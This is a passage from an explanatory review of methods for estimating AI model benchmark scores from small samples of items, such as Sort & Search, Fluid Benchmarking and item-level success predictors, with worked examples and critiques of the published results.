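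In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 such methods on 19 benchmarks, which covered language tasks and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each benchmark had item results for between about 80 and 448 models. Some models were sources, whose results on every item the methods could use. The others were targets, which the methods could normally test on only 50 items. The error measure was the average absolute difference between the estimated and true totals.

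The first test used a random 75% of the models as sources and the rest as targets, so the two groups were alike. The second used the weaker half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets, as when a developer evaluates a new model that is better than all the old ones. Each test was repeated 100 times.

The table gives the average error in percentage points for seven of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
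|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Residual-corrected estimate | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random sample plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, combined with Anchor Points | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

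For similar models, a simple method did almost as well as any. It draws 50 items at random and fits a regression on the source models to predict a model's total from its results on those items. On average across benchmarks, its error was 37% lower than that of the plain mean. Using the best of 10,000 random samples only increased the reduction to 42%, so the choice of items mattered much less than learning how the tested items relate to the total.

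For stronger models, the same regression missed by 13.6 points, about three times as much as the plain mean. Testing 200 items instead of 50 barely helped, because averaging can't remove this kind of shared error. The regression was fitted only on weak models, so its training data contained no high totals, and its penalty on large weights probably pulls its estimates towards the totals in that data. The four methods missing from the table were off by 8.2 to 16.6 points with 50 items.

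Only the residual-corrected estimate still beat the plain mean on average, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues call it augmented inverse propensity weighting, but their formula reduces to the one above. For each new model, they fit a regression that predicts its result on an item from the source models' results on that item. The residuals come from the new model's own results, so they show when the predictions are too low.

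Its advantage was modest, though. With 50 items, it reduced the error by 30% for similar models, about what you would expect if its predictions explained half the variance. For stronger models, it reduced the error by 13%, which corresponds to explaining about a quarter of the variance, and with 200 items the reduction fell to 2%.

The combined tinyBenchmarks method also did better than the paper's emphasis on failure suggests. With 50 items, it was only 0.1 points worse than the plain mean on the stronger models. The large failures came from methods that learn to predict the total directly from a few results, or that fill in the matrix using patterns in the old models.

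To find out why methods failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each target model got the same items right and wrong as the source models, correcting for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does. For nearly every method except the plain mean, prediction errors were larger when this agreement was lower. So most of these methods depend on item-level patterns carrying over to the new model, even though they output a single number.

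For stronger models, a plain random sample with twice as many items beats every other method. The plain mean with 100 items missed by 3.1 points, while the best alternative with 50 missed by 4.0. The paper also concludes that this holds for similar models, but its own averages contradict that. The regression with 50 items missed by 2.9 points, while the plain mean with 100 missed by 3.3.

The second test is harder than predicting scores for many real releases, because it leaves out the models between the weaker half and the top 30%. A developer who already has full results for last month's best model has a smaller accuracy gap to extrapolate across. On ImageNet, when all source models were below 80% accuracy, the regression still beat the plain mean for new models close to that range, but it got worse as the new models' accuracy rose further above it. The plain mean or the residual-corrected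 estimate is safer for an evaluator who can't tell in advance how much better a new model will be.

### Choosing items by what they demand

All of these methods except the plain mean need item results from older models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. Scales++ instead chooses items by their content. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. Scales++ groups items with similar ratings, tests the model being evaluated on one item from each group, and weights the results by group size to estimate its benchmark score. It also uses the ratings to predict the model's success on each untested item, which gives a second estimate, and combines the two.

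Bean and colleagues evaluated Scales++ on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has 28,659 items across six benchmarks, and held out the 95 most recent of 395 models for testing. With 143 items, or 0.5% of the total, the average error was 2.9 points. They report that this is 63% better than random selection, which implies an error of about 8 points for the random sample. An error that large is hard to explain, because for a model scoring 70%, a random sample of 143 items has a standard error of 3.8 points and an average absolute error of about 3.1. If random selection had produced an average error of about 3.1 points, Scales++ would have had almost no advantage in accuracy.

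The saving in preparation is easier to believe. Rating an item takes 16 calls to a language model, while running 300 older models on the whole benchmark takes about 300 calls per item. But 16 calls per item is still as many as testing 16 models in full, so for a benchmark with no earlier results, the method reduces the total number of calls only from about the 17th model onwards. A lighter version replaces GPT-4o with a small network trained to imitate such ratings and rates the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

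The predicted overall score can also be accurate when the predicted scores for its parts are not. In a separate comparison across several sample sizes, the average error was 2.4 points on factual knowledge but 11.1 on science questions. Some of the smaller benchmarks contributed as few as five items, so these figures are noisy.

### Replacing the total with an ability

Fluid Benchmarking, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, changes both the choice of items and the way it combines the results. It gives each item a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. After every answer it updates its estimate of the model's ability, then picks the remaining item with the most information:

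information = discrimination² × p(1 − p),

where p is the model's estimated chance of success on that item. For a given discrimination, an item with a 50% chance carries about five times as much information as one with a 95% chance. A strong model therefore gets harder items than a weak one, as in adaptive exams for people.

This makes the share of correct answers useless as a score, because both models would tend to solve about half of their items. Fluid Benchmarking reports the estimated ability instead. An evaluator who needs a percentage could average the model's predicted chance of solving each item over the whole benchmark, but Hofmann and colleagues judged their method by rankings and training curves, not by predicted totals.

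Six language models were tested on six benchmarks at 61 to 94 points during training. Rank distance measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same skill. Variation measures how much the score jumps between successive training points, relative to the overall gain. Lower is better for both.

| Method, 50 items per benchmark | Rank distance | Variation |
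|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random items, estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement in ranking came from scoring models by estimated ability instead of the share of items correct, and most of the drop in variation came from choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, the gain in ranking nearly disappeared (8.3, against 9.1 for the share correct), but variation was still about half as large. tinyBenchmarks, which uses the same items for every model, had a variation of 30.5 with 100 items, worse than the 19.8 for a random sample of that size.

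Choosing items adaptively also avoids mislabelled ones. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, a random sample of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sample. The method rarely picks a mislabelled item because such an item tends to have low discrimination, meaning that strong models are marked wrong on it about as often as weak ones.

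The method has trouble with models stronger than those used to fit the item difficulties. Items that no older model solved all get nearly the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model reaches these items quickly, and the method then cannot distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly as results from newer models come in.

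## How can a ranking of items by difficulty predict the answers not tested?

If a new model solves most items up to some level of difficulty and fails most of the harder ones, finding that level is enough to predict its whole row of the response matrix. Sort & Search, the method of Prabhu and colleagues, does this without estimating the model's ability or fitting a formula. It needs the results of earlier models and the new model's answers to a small number of items.

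### Sorting the items

The method ranks items by how many earlier models solved them. In the made-up matrix from the start, all three models solved item 1, two solved each of items 2 and 3, and one solved each of items 4, 5 and 6. The items are already in order from easy to hard, but the counts don't distinguish the last three, even though model A solved item 4 and model B solved items 5 and 6.

Large benchmarks have far more ties. With 50 earlier models, only 51 counts are possible, so in a set of 1.98 million images, an average of about 39,000 images share each count. Prabhu and colleagues tried two ways of breaking ties. One replaced each 1 or 0 with the classifier's confidence in the correct label, which made the predictions worse. The other re-sorted each tied group using only the models whose switch from success to failure fell inside that group. This raised Cohen's kappa by about 0.02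 when they tested more than 1,024 images. Their main results use the simple count.

The ideal order would make every earlier model's row as close as possible to a run of ones followed by a run of zeros. Finding this order is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it exactly. Counting is a substitute that needs little computation or memory. By contrast, Prabhu and colleagues estimate that Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, which compare items in pairs, would need well over 10 terabytes of memory on benchmarks of this size.

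### Finding the cut

Suppose first that the evaluator has the new model's result on every item, in order from easy to hard. Sort & Search counts each success as +1 and each failure as −1 and keeps a running sum. It cuts the list where the sum is highest, then predicts success up to the cut and failure after it. Here are two rows of ten items.

| Item, easiest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
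|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model's results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Running sum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second model's results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running sum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The first model's sum reaches its maximum of 3 at item 5 and again at item 7. Cutting at the first maximum gives the prediction 1111100000. Two of the ten predictions are wrong, a false pass on item 3 and a false fail on item 7, so the item error is 0.2. The predicted and true totals are both 5 out of 10, so the total error is 0.

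The second model's sum peaks at item 9, so the predicted results are 1111111110. Items 4 and 7 are false passes, so the item error is again 0.2. This time both mistakes raise the predicted total, which is 9 out of 10. The true total is 7, so the total error is also 0.2.

The highest running sum always gives the cut with the fewest wrong items. A cut at position k makes one mistake for every failure up to k and one for every success after k. The successes after k are all the model's successes minus those up to k, so:

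number of mistakes = all successes − (successes up to k − failures up to k)

The bracket is the running sum at k, and the first term doesn't depend on k. The second model has 7 successes and a highest sum of 5, so it has 7 − 5 = 2 mistakes. Prabhu and colleagues prove the same result by comparing cuts in pairs. If a model fails nearly every item and its sum never rises above zero, the best cut is before the first item.

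This rule doesn't ensure that the predicted total is correct. A cut at item 7 would predict the second model's true total of 7, but it would mispredict four items instead of two. For the first model, a cut at item 7 mispredicts as many items as a cut at item 5, but it overstates the total by 20 points. Whether the predicted total is exact can therefore depend on how the program breaks a tie.

Sort & Search also tends to overestimate the totals of strong models and underestimate those of weak ones. On a long list, the cut falls roughly where the model's success rate drops below 50%. Suppose a model's success rate falls in a straight line from 90% on the easiest items to 30% on the hardest. It solves 60% of the benchmark, but its success rate passes 50% two thirds of the way down the list, so Sort & Search predicts a total of 67%. If the rate instead falls from 70% to 10%, the model solves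 40% and the predicted total is 33%. These errors arise for the same reason that rounding a chance of 0.7 to 1 lowers the item error but makes the total less accurate.

### Testing only some of the items

In practice, the evaluator tests the new model on a few evenly spaced items from the sorted list, finds the cut among them, and scales its position to the full list. Suppose the second model takes only items 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Its results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, and the running sum is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3. The sum first reaches its maximum at the third of the five tested items, 60% of the way along, so the cut on the full list is at item 6. The resulting prediction, 1111110000, is wrong on items 4, 8 and 9.

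Even spacing ensures that the tested items cover every level of difficulty. With only eight tested images, it raised kappa by about 0.10 over random selection, but the advantage disappeared as the number of tested images grew.

An evaluator can use the same answers both to predict the untested items, with the cut, and to estimate the total score, with the share of tested items the model solved. That share is usually a slightly better estimate of the total than a random sample of the same size would give, because the tested items are spread evenly over the difficulties.

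### The image experiments

Prabhu and colleagues tried the method on two collections of labelled images. One has 1.69 million images and extends CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories such as dogs and cats. The other has 1.98 million and extends ImageNet. Artificially corrupted images make up more than half of the first collection and nearly half of the second, and both also contain pictures made by image generators.

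| | CIFAR-10 collection | ImageNet collection |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,697,682 | 1,986,310 |
| Classifiers | 31,250 | 167 |
| Used to sort the images | 6,000 | 50 |
| Treated as new | 25,250 | 117 |

The item error of 0.15 to 0.17 mentioned earlier came from testing each new classifier on 100 images. In the ImageNet collection, that was about one tested image for every 20,000 untested ones.

A simple baseline for judging that figure is to predict the same result for every image, success or failure, whichever is more common for that classifier. For a classifier with 10% accuracy, the baseline's item error is 0.10, lower than the method's average. At 50% accuracy, its error is 0.50. If the accuracies of the ImageNet classifiers were spread evenly over their range of about 10% to 70%, the baseline's error would average 0.33, about twice that of Sort & Search. This suggests that the method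 improves considerably on the baseline, at least for models of middling accuracy.

The nearest-neighbour baseline, which copies the most similar earlier model, came within about one point of Sort & Search even though it doesn't rank items by difficulty. The gain over blind guessing may therefore come less from the ranking than from the overlap in what classifiers get right.

The method cuts computing time on one graphics processor from 180 days to about 5 hours, which Prabhu and colleagues call a thousandfold reduction. That figure is based on testing each new model on 2,048 images, which is 1/829 of the CIFAR-10 collection and 1/970 of the ImageNet one. It leaves out the full runs needed to sort the images. Someone starting with no results would have to run 19% of the CIFAR-10 classifiers and 30% of the ImageNet ones on every image, so computing time for the whole project would fall about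 fivefold for CIFAR-10 and threefold for ImageNet. The reduction approaches a thousandfold only for models added later.

### How well the method predicts totals

The later version of the paper reports no total errors for Sort & Search, in the main text or in the appendices. The earlier version of the work by Prabhu and colleagues measured total error at 13 sample sizes, from 8 to 32,768 images, and fitted a curve of the form

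total error = c × (number of tested images)^p.

The exponent p was −0.18 on the CIFAR-10 collection and −0.23 on the ImageNet one. These exponents indicate slow convergence, although Prabhu and colleagues took them as a sign of very fast convergence. A plain random sample has an exponent of −0.5, so four times as many images halve its error. Halving the error here takes about 47 times as many images on the CIFAR-10 collection and about 20 times as many on the ImageNet one. A lasting error from the position of the cut would produce such a flat curve.

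On the CIFAR-10 collection, the correlation between the totals predicted by Sort & Search and the true totals rose from 0.81 with 32 tested images to 0.98 with 4,096. The mean score on a random sample might have done better. If the true totals of the ImageNet classifiers had a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean score on 1,024 random images would correlate with them at about 0.99, compared with the 0.97 reported for Sort & Search. The plain mean is therefore the safer choice for estimating a total, though Sort & Search is worth using to predict results on individual items.

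### Adding new images

The same procedure works with the roles of models and items swapped. To add a new image, the evaluator sorts the models from weakest to strongest, runs an evenly spaced selection of them on the image, and finds the point in the order above which models tend to get it right. Prabhu and colleagues tested this on about 500,000 held-out images from the CIFAR-10 collection. Running 64 of the 31,250 classifiers on each image gave an item error below 0.15.

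Predicted rows can also be added to the matrix to help predict the next model's results. On the ImageNet collection, Prabhu and colleagues added models one after another and found that errors did not build up and the order of the images stayed exactly the same. The order can't change because a predicted row is always ones followed by zeros in the current order, so adding it to the counts can't move a harder item ahead of an easier one. Predicted rows therefore add no information about difficulty. If the order is wrong for newer models, they will preserve the mistake, and only full or separately chosen runs can correct it.

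### The error that more testing can't remove

With all ten items tested, the best cut for the second model was at item 9, and it still gave the wrong prediction for two items. With only five tested, the evaluator placed the cut at item 6 and got three wrong. Prabhu and colleagues separate two sources of error. One is the item error of the best possible cut, here 0.2. The other is the distance between that cut and the one the evaluator found, here three items, or 0.3. Their sum, 0.5, is only an upper limit on the actual item error, which is 0.3 here, because moving the cut corrects some predictions while spoiling others.

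On both image collections, the gap between the cuts fell to almost nothing within 100 to 1,000 tested images. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the order. A new classifier would get some images wrong that most classifiers got right, and get some right that most got wrong. Sorting with 100 models instead of 10 raised kappa by at most about 0.04, so a better estimate of the common order helps a little, but the rest of the error arises because the order of difficulty differs between models.

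Prabhu and colleagues call this remainder aleatoric, meaning due to chance, and describe it as irreducible, but it is irreducible only for a method that applies one cutoff to one ranking. An image classifier normally gives the same answer every time for the same picture, so a predictor with more information about the model could correctly predict its results on these images. With language models, part of the remainder would be prediction noise.

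Models' results can all be positively correlated even when the models don't share a single order of difficulty. Prabhu and colleagues defend a single order by pointing out that the correlations between different image classifiers' results were all positive, which explains why one list works fairly well. But suppose two models both solve items 1 to 4 out of ten and both fail items 9 and 10. One also solves items 5 and 6, and the other solves items 7 and 8 instead. Their results have a correlation of 0.17. Any order that ranks 5 and 6 as easier than 7 and 8 is wrong for the second model, and the reverse order is wrong for the first. With many models of each kind, the correlations would all be positive, but two lists would still predict better than one.

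Prabhu and colleagues suggest grouping models and giving each group its own difficulty order, or refusing to predict for a model that doesn't fit the order. Statistical models that account for several abilities extend the idea of using more than one order.

### Do language models share an order?

Prabhu and colleagues name the lack of tests on language models as a limitation, and nobody appears to have published a direct test since. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) pools single items from many language-model benchmarks but uses them to rank models. Its statistical method, the Plackett–Luce model, combines many partial rankings into one without filling in missing results.

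Among methods for language models, the one in *Learning More from Less* (2026) is the most similar to Sort & Search. It describes each item by a single number, the share of earlier models that solved it, which orders the items the same way as counting successes. For each new model, it fits a regression from that share to the model's results on the tested items. It then estimates the full score by combining those results with the regression's predictions for the remaining items. When few earlier models were available, using this single number recovered the ranking of models more reliably than using each earlier model's results separately.

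For the second ten-item row, a sloping line can recover the model's true score, which a hard cut misses. Suppose the shares fall evenly from 0.95 on item 1 to 0.05 on item 10. An ordinary least-squares line, without the published method's penalty on steep slopes, gives the model a chance of about 0.95 on item 1, falling to 0.45 on item 10. Rounding these chances at 0.5 gives the cut at item 9 again, but the unrounded chances average 0.7, which is the true score. The regression still relies on a single order of items, but it can give the items before the cut a chance of success below 1.

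Whether language models share an order of difficulty closely enough to predict untested answers depends on how strict the requirement is. Under the strict requirement, known as a Guttman scale, a model that solves one item also solves every easier one. Under the looser one, the chance of success only has to fall steadily as items get harder. *Zipbench* (2026) finds the looser pattern when it plots each language model's success rate against item difficulty, and takes it as support for a single underlying ability. It also gives an example of evidence against a single ability, in which two models have the same score but one solves only the odd-numbered items and the other only the even-numbered ones.

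These plots are limited as evidence about single items because each point averages over items of similar difficulty, which hides individual results just as a total score does. If two models each solve 70% of the items in a narrow difficulty band, their curves look the same there whether the models fail on the same 30% or on different items.

*JE-IRT* (2025) finds that stronger language models routinely miss items that weaker ones solve. It fits an item response model with a difficulty and a discrimination for each item. For many items, discrimination was close to zero or negative, meaning that more able models were no more likely, or even less likely, to answer correctly. The item response model also predicted near-unanimous success or failure on 42.5% of 3,000 items, but the language models were unanimous on only 2.7%.

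That rules out the strict version. It is weaker evidence against the looser one, because chance alone will make a strong model miss some items that a weak one solves, and a wrong answer key can turn an item's discrimination negative. The very confident predictions on so many items also suggest that the fit went wrong. Whatever the cause, a method that splits the list at one sharp cutoff will make many mistakes on data like these.

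Difficulty measured in another way may be an even poorer guide. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) tested language models on China's university entrance examination and rated the questions by combining human judgement with an Elo system, the kind used to rank chess players. Scores varied widely among questions of similar difficulty, and the correlation between difficulty and score was low. This isn't direct evidence against Sort & Search, because the models are old and the ratings were not simple counts of how many models had succeeded on each question. But it is a reason not to replace those counts with human judgements of difficulty.

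The image experiments also did not test the case that matters most to a developer, a new model stronger than all the old ones, because the classifiers treated as new were drawn at random from the same pool as those used for sorting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested several other prediction methods on seven language-model datasets, using the weaker half or the weaker 70% of models to predict results for the top 30%. The plain mean of a random sample beat every method except the residual-corrected estimate. This result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings.

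Sort & Search places the cut using the new model's own answers, so it can put the cut further down the list for a stronger model. But earlier models' results can't rank the items that none of them solved. Suppose these items make up the last 30% of a benchmark, and a much stronger model solves everything before them and a random 60% of them, for a true score of 88%. Because successes outnumber failures throughout the last 30%, the cut falls after the last item, and the method predicts a perfect score without identifying any of the failures.

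## How well can success on a single unseen item be predicted?

Sort & Search needs earlier models' answers to every item it ranks. A question a user has just typed has no such answers, so a predictor has to work from the question itself. Such predictors range from barely better than chance to fairly good, and they usually do worse on kinds of questions that weren't in their training data.

### What each kind of predictor knows

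| Predictor | What it knows about the item | What it knows about the model | Can it handle an item no model has tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | Earlier models' answers to it | Its answers to other items | No |
| Assessor for one model | Features of the text | Its results on thousands of items | Yes |
| Assessor for many models | Features of the text | Its results on a short reference set | Yes |
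| Rated demands | Ratings of the skills and knowledge it requires | A profile of its abilities | Yes |

"Unseen" can therefore mean new only to the tested model, as in item response theory, or new to everyone.

The text features are usually embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. An assessor that uses them learns which groups of similar questions the model tends to fail. For a programming task, the features could also describe the code repository and the tests a solution has to pass.

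### Discrimination and several abilities

The one-parameter formula assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter version gives each item a discrimination a as well as a difficulty d. For a model with ability θ,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d))).

Suppose two items have difficulty 0, but one has discrimination 2 and the other 0.5. A model with ability 1 has an 88% chance of answering the first correctly and a 62% chance on the second. For a model with ability −1, the chances are 12% and 38%. The gap between the models is 76 points on the first item and 24 on the second, so a result on the first is much better evidence of which model is better. Hofmann and colleagues used this formula to choose items adaptively. Xu and colleagues used a similar formula, with the normal curve in place of the logistic one, and added a second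 trait for how briefly a model reasons. Because they let the two traits be correlated, the length of a model's reasoning also affects the estimate of its ability.

As long as the discriminations are positive, this formula still can't put models A and B from the made-up matrix each ahead on different items. Multidimensional item response theory gives each model several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and gives each item a weight k for each of them:

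chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ + … − d))).

Suppose model A has an algebra ability of 1.5 and a reading ability of 0, while model B has an algebra ability of 0 and a reading ability of 1.5. On an item that depends only on reading, with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1, A has a 38% chance of answering correctly and B has a 73% chance. On an equally difficult algebra item, the chances are reversed.

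The extra abilities can help only a little if models differ mostly in general strength. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in the answers of a varied set of language models. Their formula therefore includes a general ability that counts equally on every item, alongside the specific ones. Extra abilities also mean more numbers to estimate, and the team fit at least four per item (a difficulty, a discrimination and the weights) to the right-or-wrong answers of just 55 models.

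### Measuring whether a predictor tells items apart

Most of this research reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen item the model solved had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen item it failed, with ties counting as half.

Suppose the predictor gives chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three items that a model solves, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that it fails. The solved item has the higher chance in five of the six pairs of a solved and a failed item (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random predictions give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

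The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Subtracting 0.2 from all five chances leaves it at 0.83 but lowers the predicted total by 20 points. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the extreme example of a predictor that assigns 0.51 to every success and 0.49 to every failure, which has a perfect AUC but poor calibration. However, unlike the Brier score, the AUC of a useless predictor is the same whether the model solves 20% or 90% of the items, which makes the AUC easier to compare across models.

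An AUC of 0.8 sounds better than it is for finding failures. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 items, and a reviewer checks the 20 that the predictor rates lowest. If the ratings of solved and failed items follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer can expect to find this many of the 20 failures:

| AUC | Failures among the 20 lowest-rated items |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 10 |
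| 0.9 | 13 |

At 0.8, the reviewer finds half of the failures, two and a half times as many as by chance. But yes-or-no predictions made from these ratings would have no lower item error than predicting success on every item, as with the earlier predictor that flagged ten failures.

### Predicting from the text of the question

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared assessors trained for one model with an assessor shared by many. They ran 14 OpenAI models on their larger collection, KindsOfReasoning, which has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets. They trained the shared assessor on older models and tested it on four versions of GPT-4, which were considerably stronger. They also used results for 30 models on 4,285 questions from HELM-Lite, a public benchmark collection, and held out the Anthropic and Meta models.

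The single-model assessor for one GPT-4 version learned from that model's results on about 26,000 questions. The shared assessor had only that model's results on 100 reference questions, plus the older models' results on the full set. When the test questions were a random sample from the same datasets, the single-model assessor always had the higher AUC, but usually by a small margin. Adding more reference questions did not clearly help, and choosing them at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. The shared assessor also nearly always matched or beat one that learned from the 100 results alone and one that pooled the older models' results and ignored the new model, which suggests that information about both the new and older models helped.

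The title *100 instances is all you need* is true only for the kinds of question used in training. When Pacchiardi and colleagues left out whole kinds of question, such as arithmetic, causal reasoning or legal questions, and tested on those, the AUC generally fell, on some tests to nearly that of random guessing. The shared assessor sometimes did worse than the simpler methods it had previously beaten. Even the single-model assessors did poorly in places, although they were trained on the tested model's answers to thousands of other questions. A shortage of answers from the new model therefore can't explain the poor results. The assessors had probably learned which topics in the training data were hard, which helped little on other topics.

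Their experiments date from 2024, and the models are long out of date. *PredictaBoard*, on which Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo also worked, repeated the exercise a year later with a broader set of models. It has results for 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, and for 38 of them on BIG-Bench Hard. The team trained 12 assessors for each model on part of MMLU-Pro, one for each combination of four kinds of text feature and three standard classifiers, which made 492 pairs of model and assessor.

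On held-out MMLU-Pro questions, most of these assessors did only slightly better or worse than guessing at random or always stating the model's average. Only a few reached an AUC near 0.7. The best Winkler's score was also low, at about 0.15. This is a version of the Brier score rescaled so that 0 means no better than always stating the model's average and 1 means perfect. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which none of the assessors had trained on, especially for calibration.

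Models with low accuracy were the hardest to predict. No assessor got a Winkler's score above 0 for them, and the richest text features did worst, a sign that the assessors were memorising their training data. The difficulty makes sense for a multiple-choice test, because a model that mostly guesses among ten options gets some right by luck, and which ones can't be predicted from the question's text. AUCs were high only for the more accurate models, though not for all of them.

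These baseline results come from simple classifiers whose only input is the question. *PredictaBoard* also allows assessors to use the model's internal activations as it processes the question, as long as they don't use its answer. The poor results are good evidence that text embeddings carry little information about which MMLU-Pro questions a model will fail, but much weaker evidence that the failures are unpredictable in principle.

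### When the less accurate model is usable on more items

A user who can send difficult questions to a person or another model needs to know how many can safely be left to the original model. *PredictaBoard* measures this with an accuracy-rejection curve. The evaluator ranks the items by the assessor's predicted chance that the model will succeed, rejects the lowest-ranked ones, and calculates the model's accuracy on the rest, repeating this for every possible rejection rate.

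In this made-up example, model A solves 8 of 10 items and model B solves 6. Each model has an assessor that ranks the items from most to least likely to be solved. In that order, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, A's results are 1011101111 and B's are 1111110000. A's assessor ranked the two failures second and sixth, while B's ranked all four failures last.

| Items accepted | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
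|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 67% | 100% |
| 7 | 71% | 86% |
| 8 | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

If the user tolerates errors on at most 10% of the accepted items, B can be used on six of the ten items and A on only one, because B's failures are predictable even though it is the less accurate model. If the user tolerates 20%, A can be used on all ten and B on only seven. The better choice therefore depends on the tolerance, and can't be determined from the models' accuracies or the assessors' AUCs alone.

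*PredictaBoard* defines a model's "predictably valid region" as the share of items that the model can keep. It scores the model and its assessor together. A model that fails every question therefore can't win by being perfectly predictable, because it has no such region. In the paper's illustration, a system with 50% accuracy beats one with 66%, and its assessor has a better Brier score (0.029 versus 0.132).

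Among the real models, the pairs with the largest regions all included one of the more accurate models. The best model solved about 75% of the MMLU-Pro test questions, so its assessor had to reject only some of them to reach 80% accuracy on the rest. When the required accuracy was 90%, the regions were far smaller, and above 95% they were close to zero for every pair. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the required accuracy, as in the example.

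These regions are somewhat optimistic because the evaluator chooses the cut-off that meets the tolerance after seeing the results on the test items. In practice, someone has to set the cut-off beforehand using older items, and the error rate on new items may be higher.

### Predicting from what an item demands

An embedding records what a question is about, but two questions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty. Another approach is to rate each question on the abilities it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) uses 18 written rubrics. An automated procedure rates each item on them, and the ratings form the item's demand profile. Comparing a model's results with the demands of the items it has tried gives the model's ability profile. The abilities include reasoning and domain knowledge,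 according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved.

If a question is rated high for logical reasoning and low for specialist knowledge, a model that usually fails at that level of reasoning will probably fail this question too, even if the model knows the subject well. The evaluator needs only the question's ratings, not earlier answers to it or an answer key. Bean and colleagues' Scales++, described earlier, relies on similar ratings.

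Ratings are more likely than embeddings to carry over to new kinds of question, because a chemistry problem and a legal problem can require the same level of reasoning. One of the Nature paper's authors claims in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that the method predicts behaviour outside the training distribution, but says they are probably biased in its favour. The claim was based on few models, at least at first. According to Krumdick and colleagues, the 2025 preprint covered 16,108 items from 63 tasks but only 15 models.

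*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combines labels of this kind with multidimensional item response theory. It defines 35 mathematical abilities, covering both knowledge, such as algebra, and thinking, such as solving problems in several steps. A language model marks which abilities each item requires, and experts check a tenth of the labels. The predictor compares the tested model's level on each required ability with the item's difficulty and passes the differences through a small neural network. The network's weights can't be negative, so a higher ability never lowers the predicted chance of a correct answer.

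They tested it on 41 models and three sets of mathematics questions. Within each set, they estimated the abilities on 90% of the questions and predicted results on the other 10%, repeating this ten times. The mean AUC was above 0.81 in every set. When they estimated the abilities on one set and predicted results on another, the mean AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.81. (The abstract gives the upper figure as 0.86.) In physics, chemistry and computer science, with separate lists of abilities, the AUC was between 0.77 and 0.79.

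Zhang, Gong and colleagues emphasise that ordinary item response theory and the model's overall accuracy both had an AUC of exactly 0.5. This was inevitable because both methods predict the same chance of success on every unseen item. Overall accuracy is one number for all items. Item response theory used a single ability, and because unseen items have no fitted difficulty, they were all given the same default difficulty and discrimination. Every comparison between a solved and a failed item is therefore a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the data.

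Their own method uses the same defaults, so its predictions for a given model differ only through the ability labels. The results are good evidence that these labels contain information about which questions a model will fail, but they don't establish that each model's profile matters, because questions that require several steps or advanced calculus may just be harder for every model. A more demanding baseline would give each new question the average success rate of all the models on questions with similar labels. If its AUC were also about 0.8, the 35 separate abilities would add nothing to the prediction.

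The difference between an AUC of 0.8 here and 0.7 in *PredictaBoard* doesn't establish that labels work better than embeddings, because the two studies used different questions and models. AUC also depends on how much the items differ in difficulty, and any reasonable predictor looks good on a test that mixes very easy and very hard problems. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the method would require running both methods on the same matrix.

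### An item-level model judged by its totals

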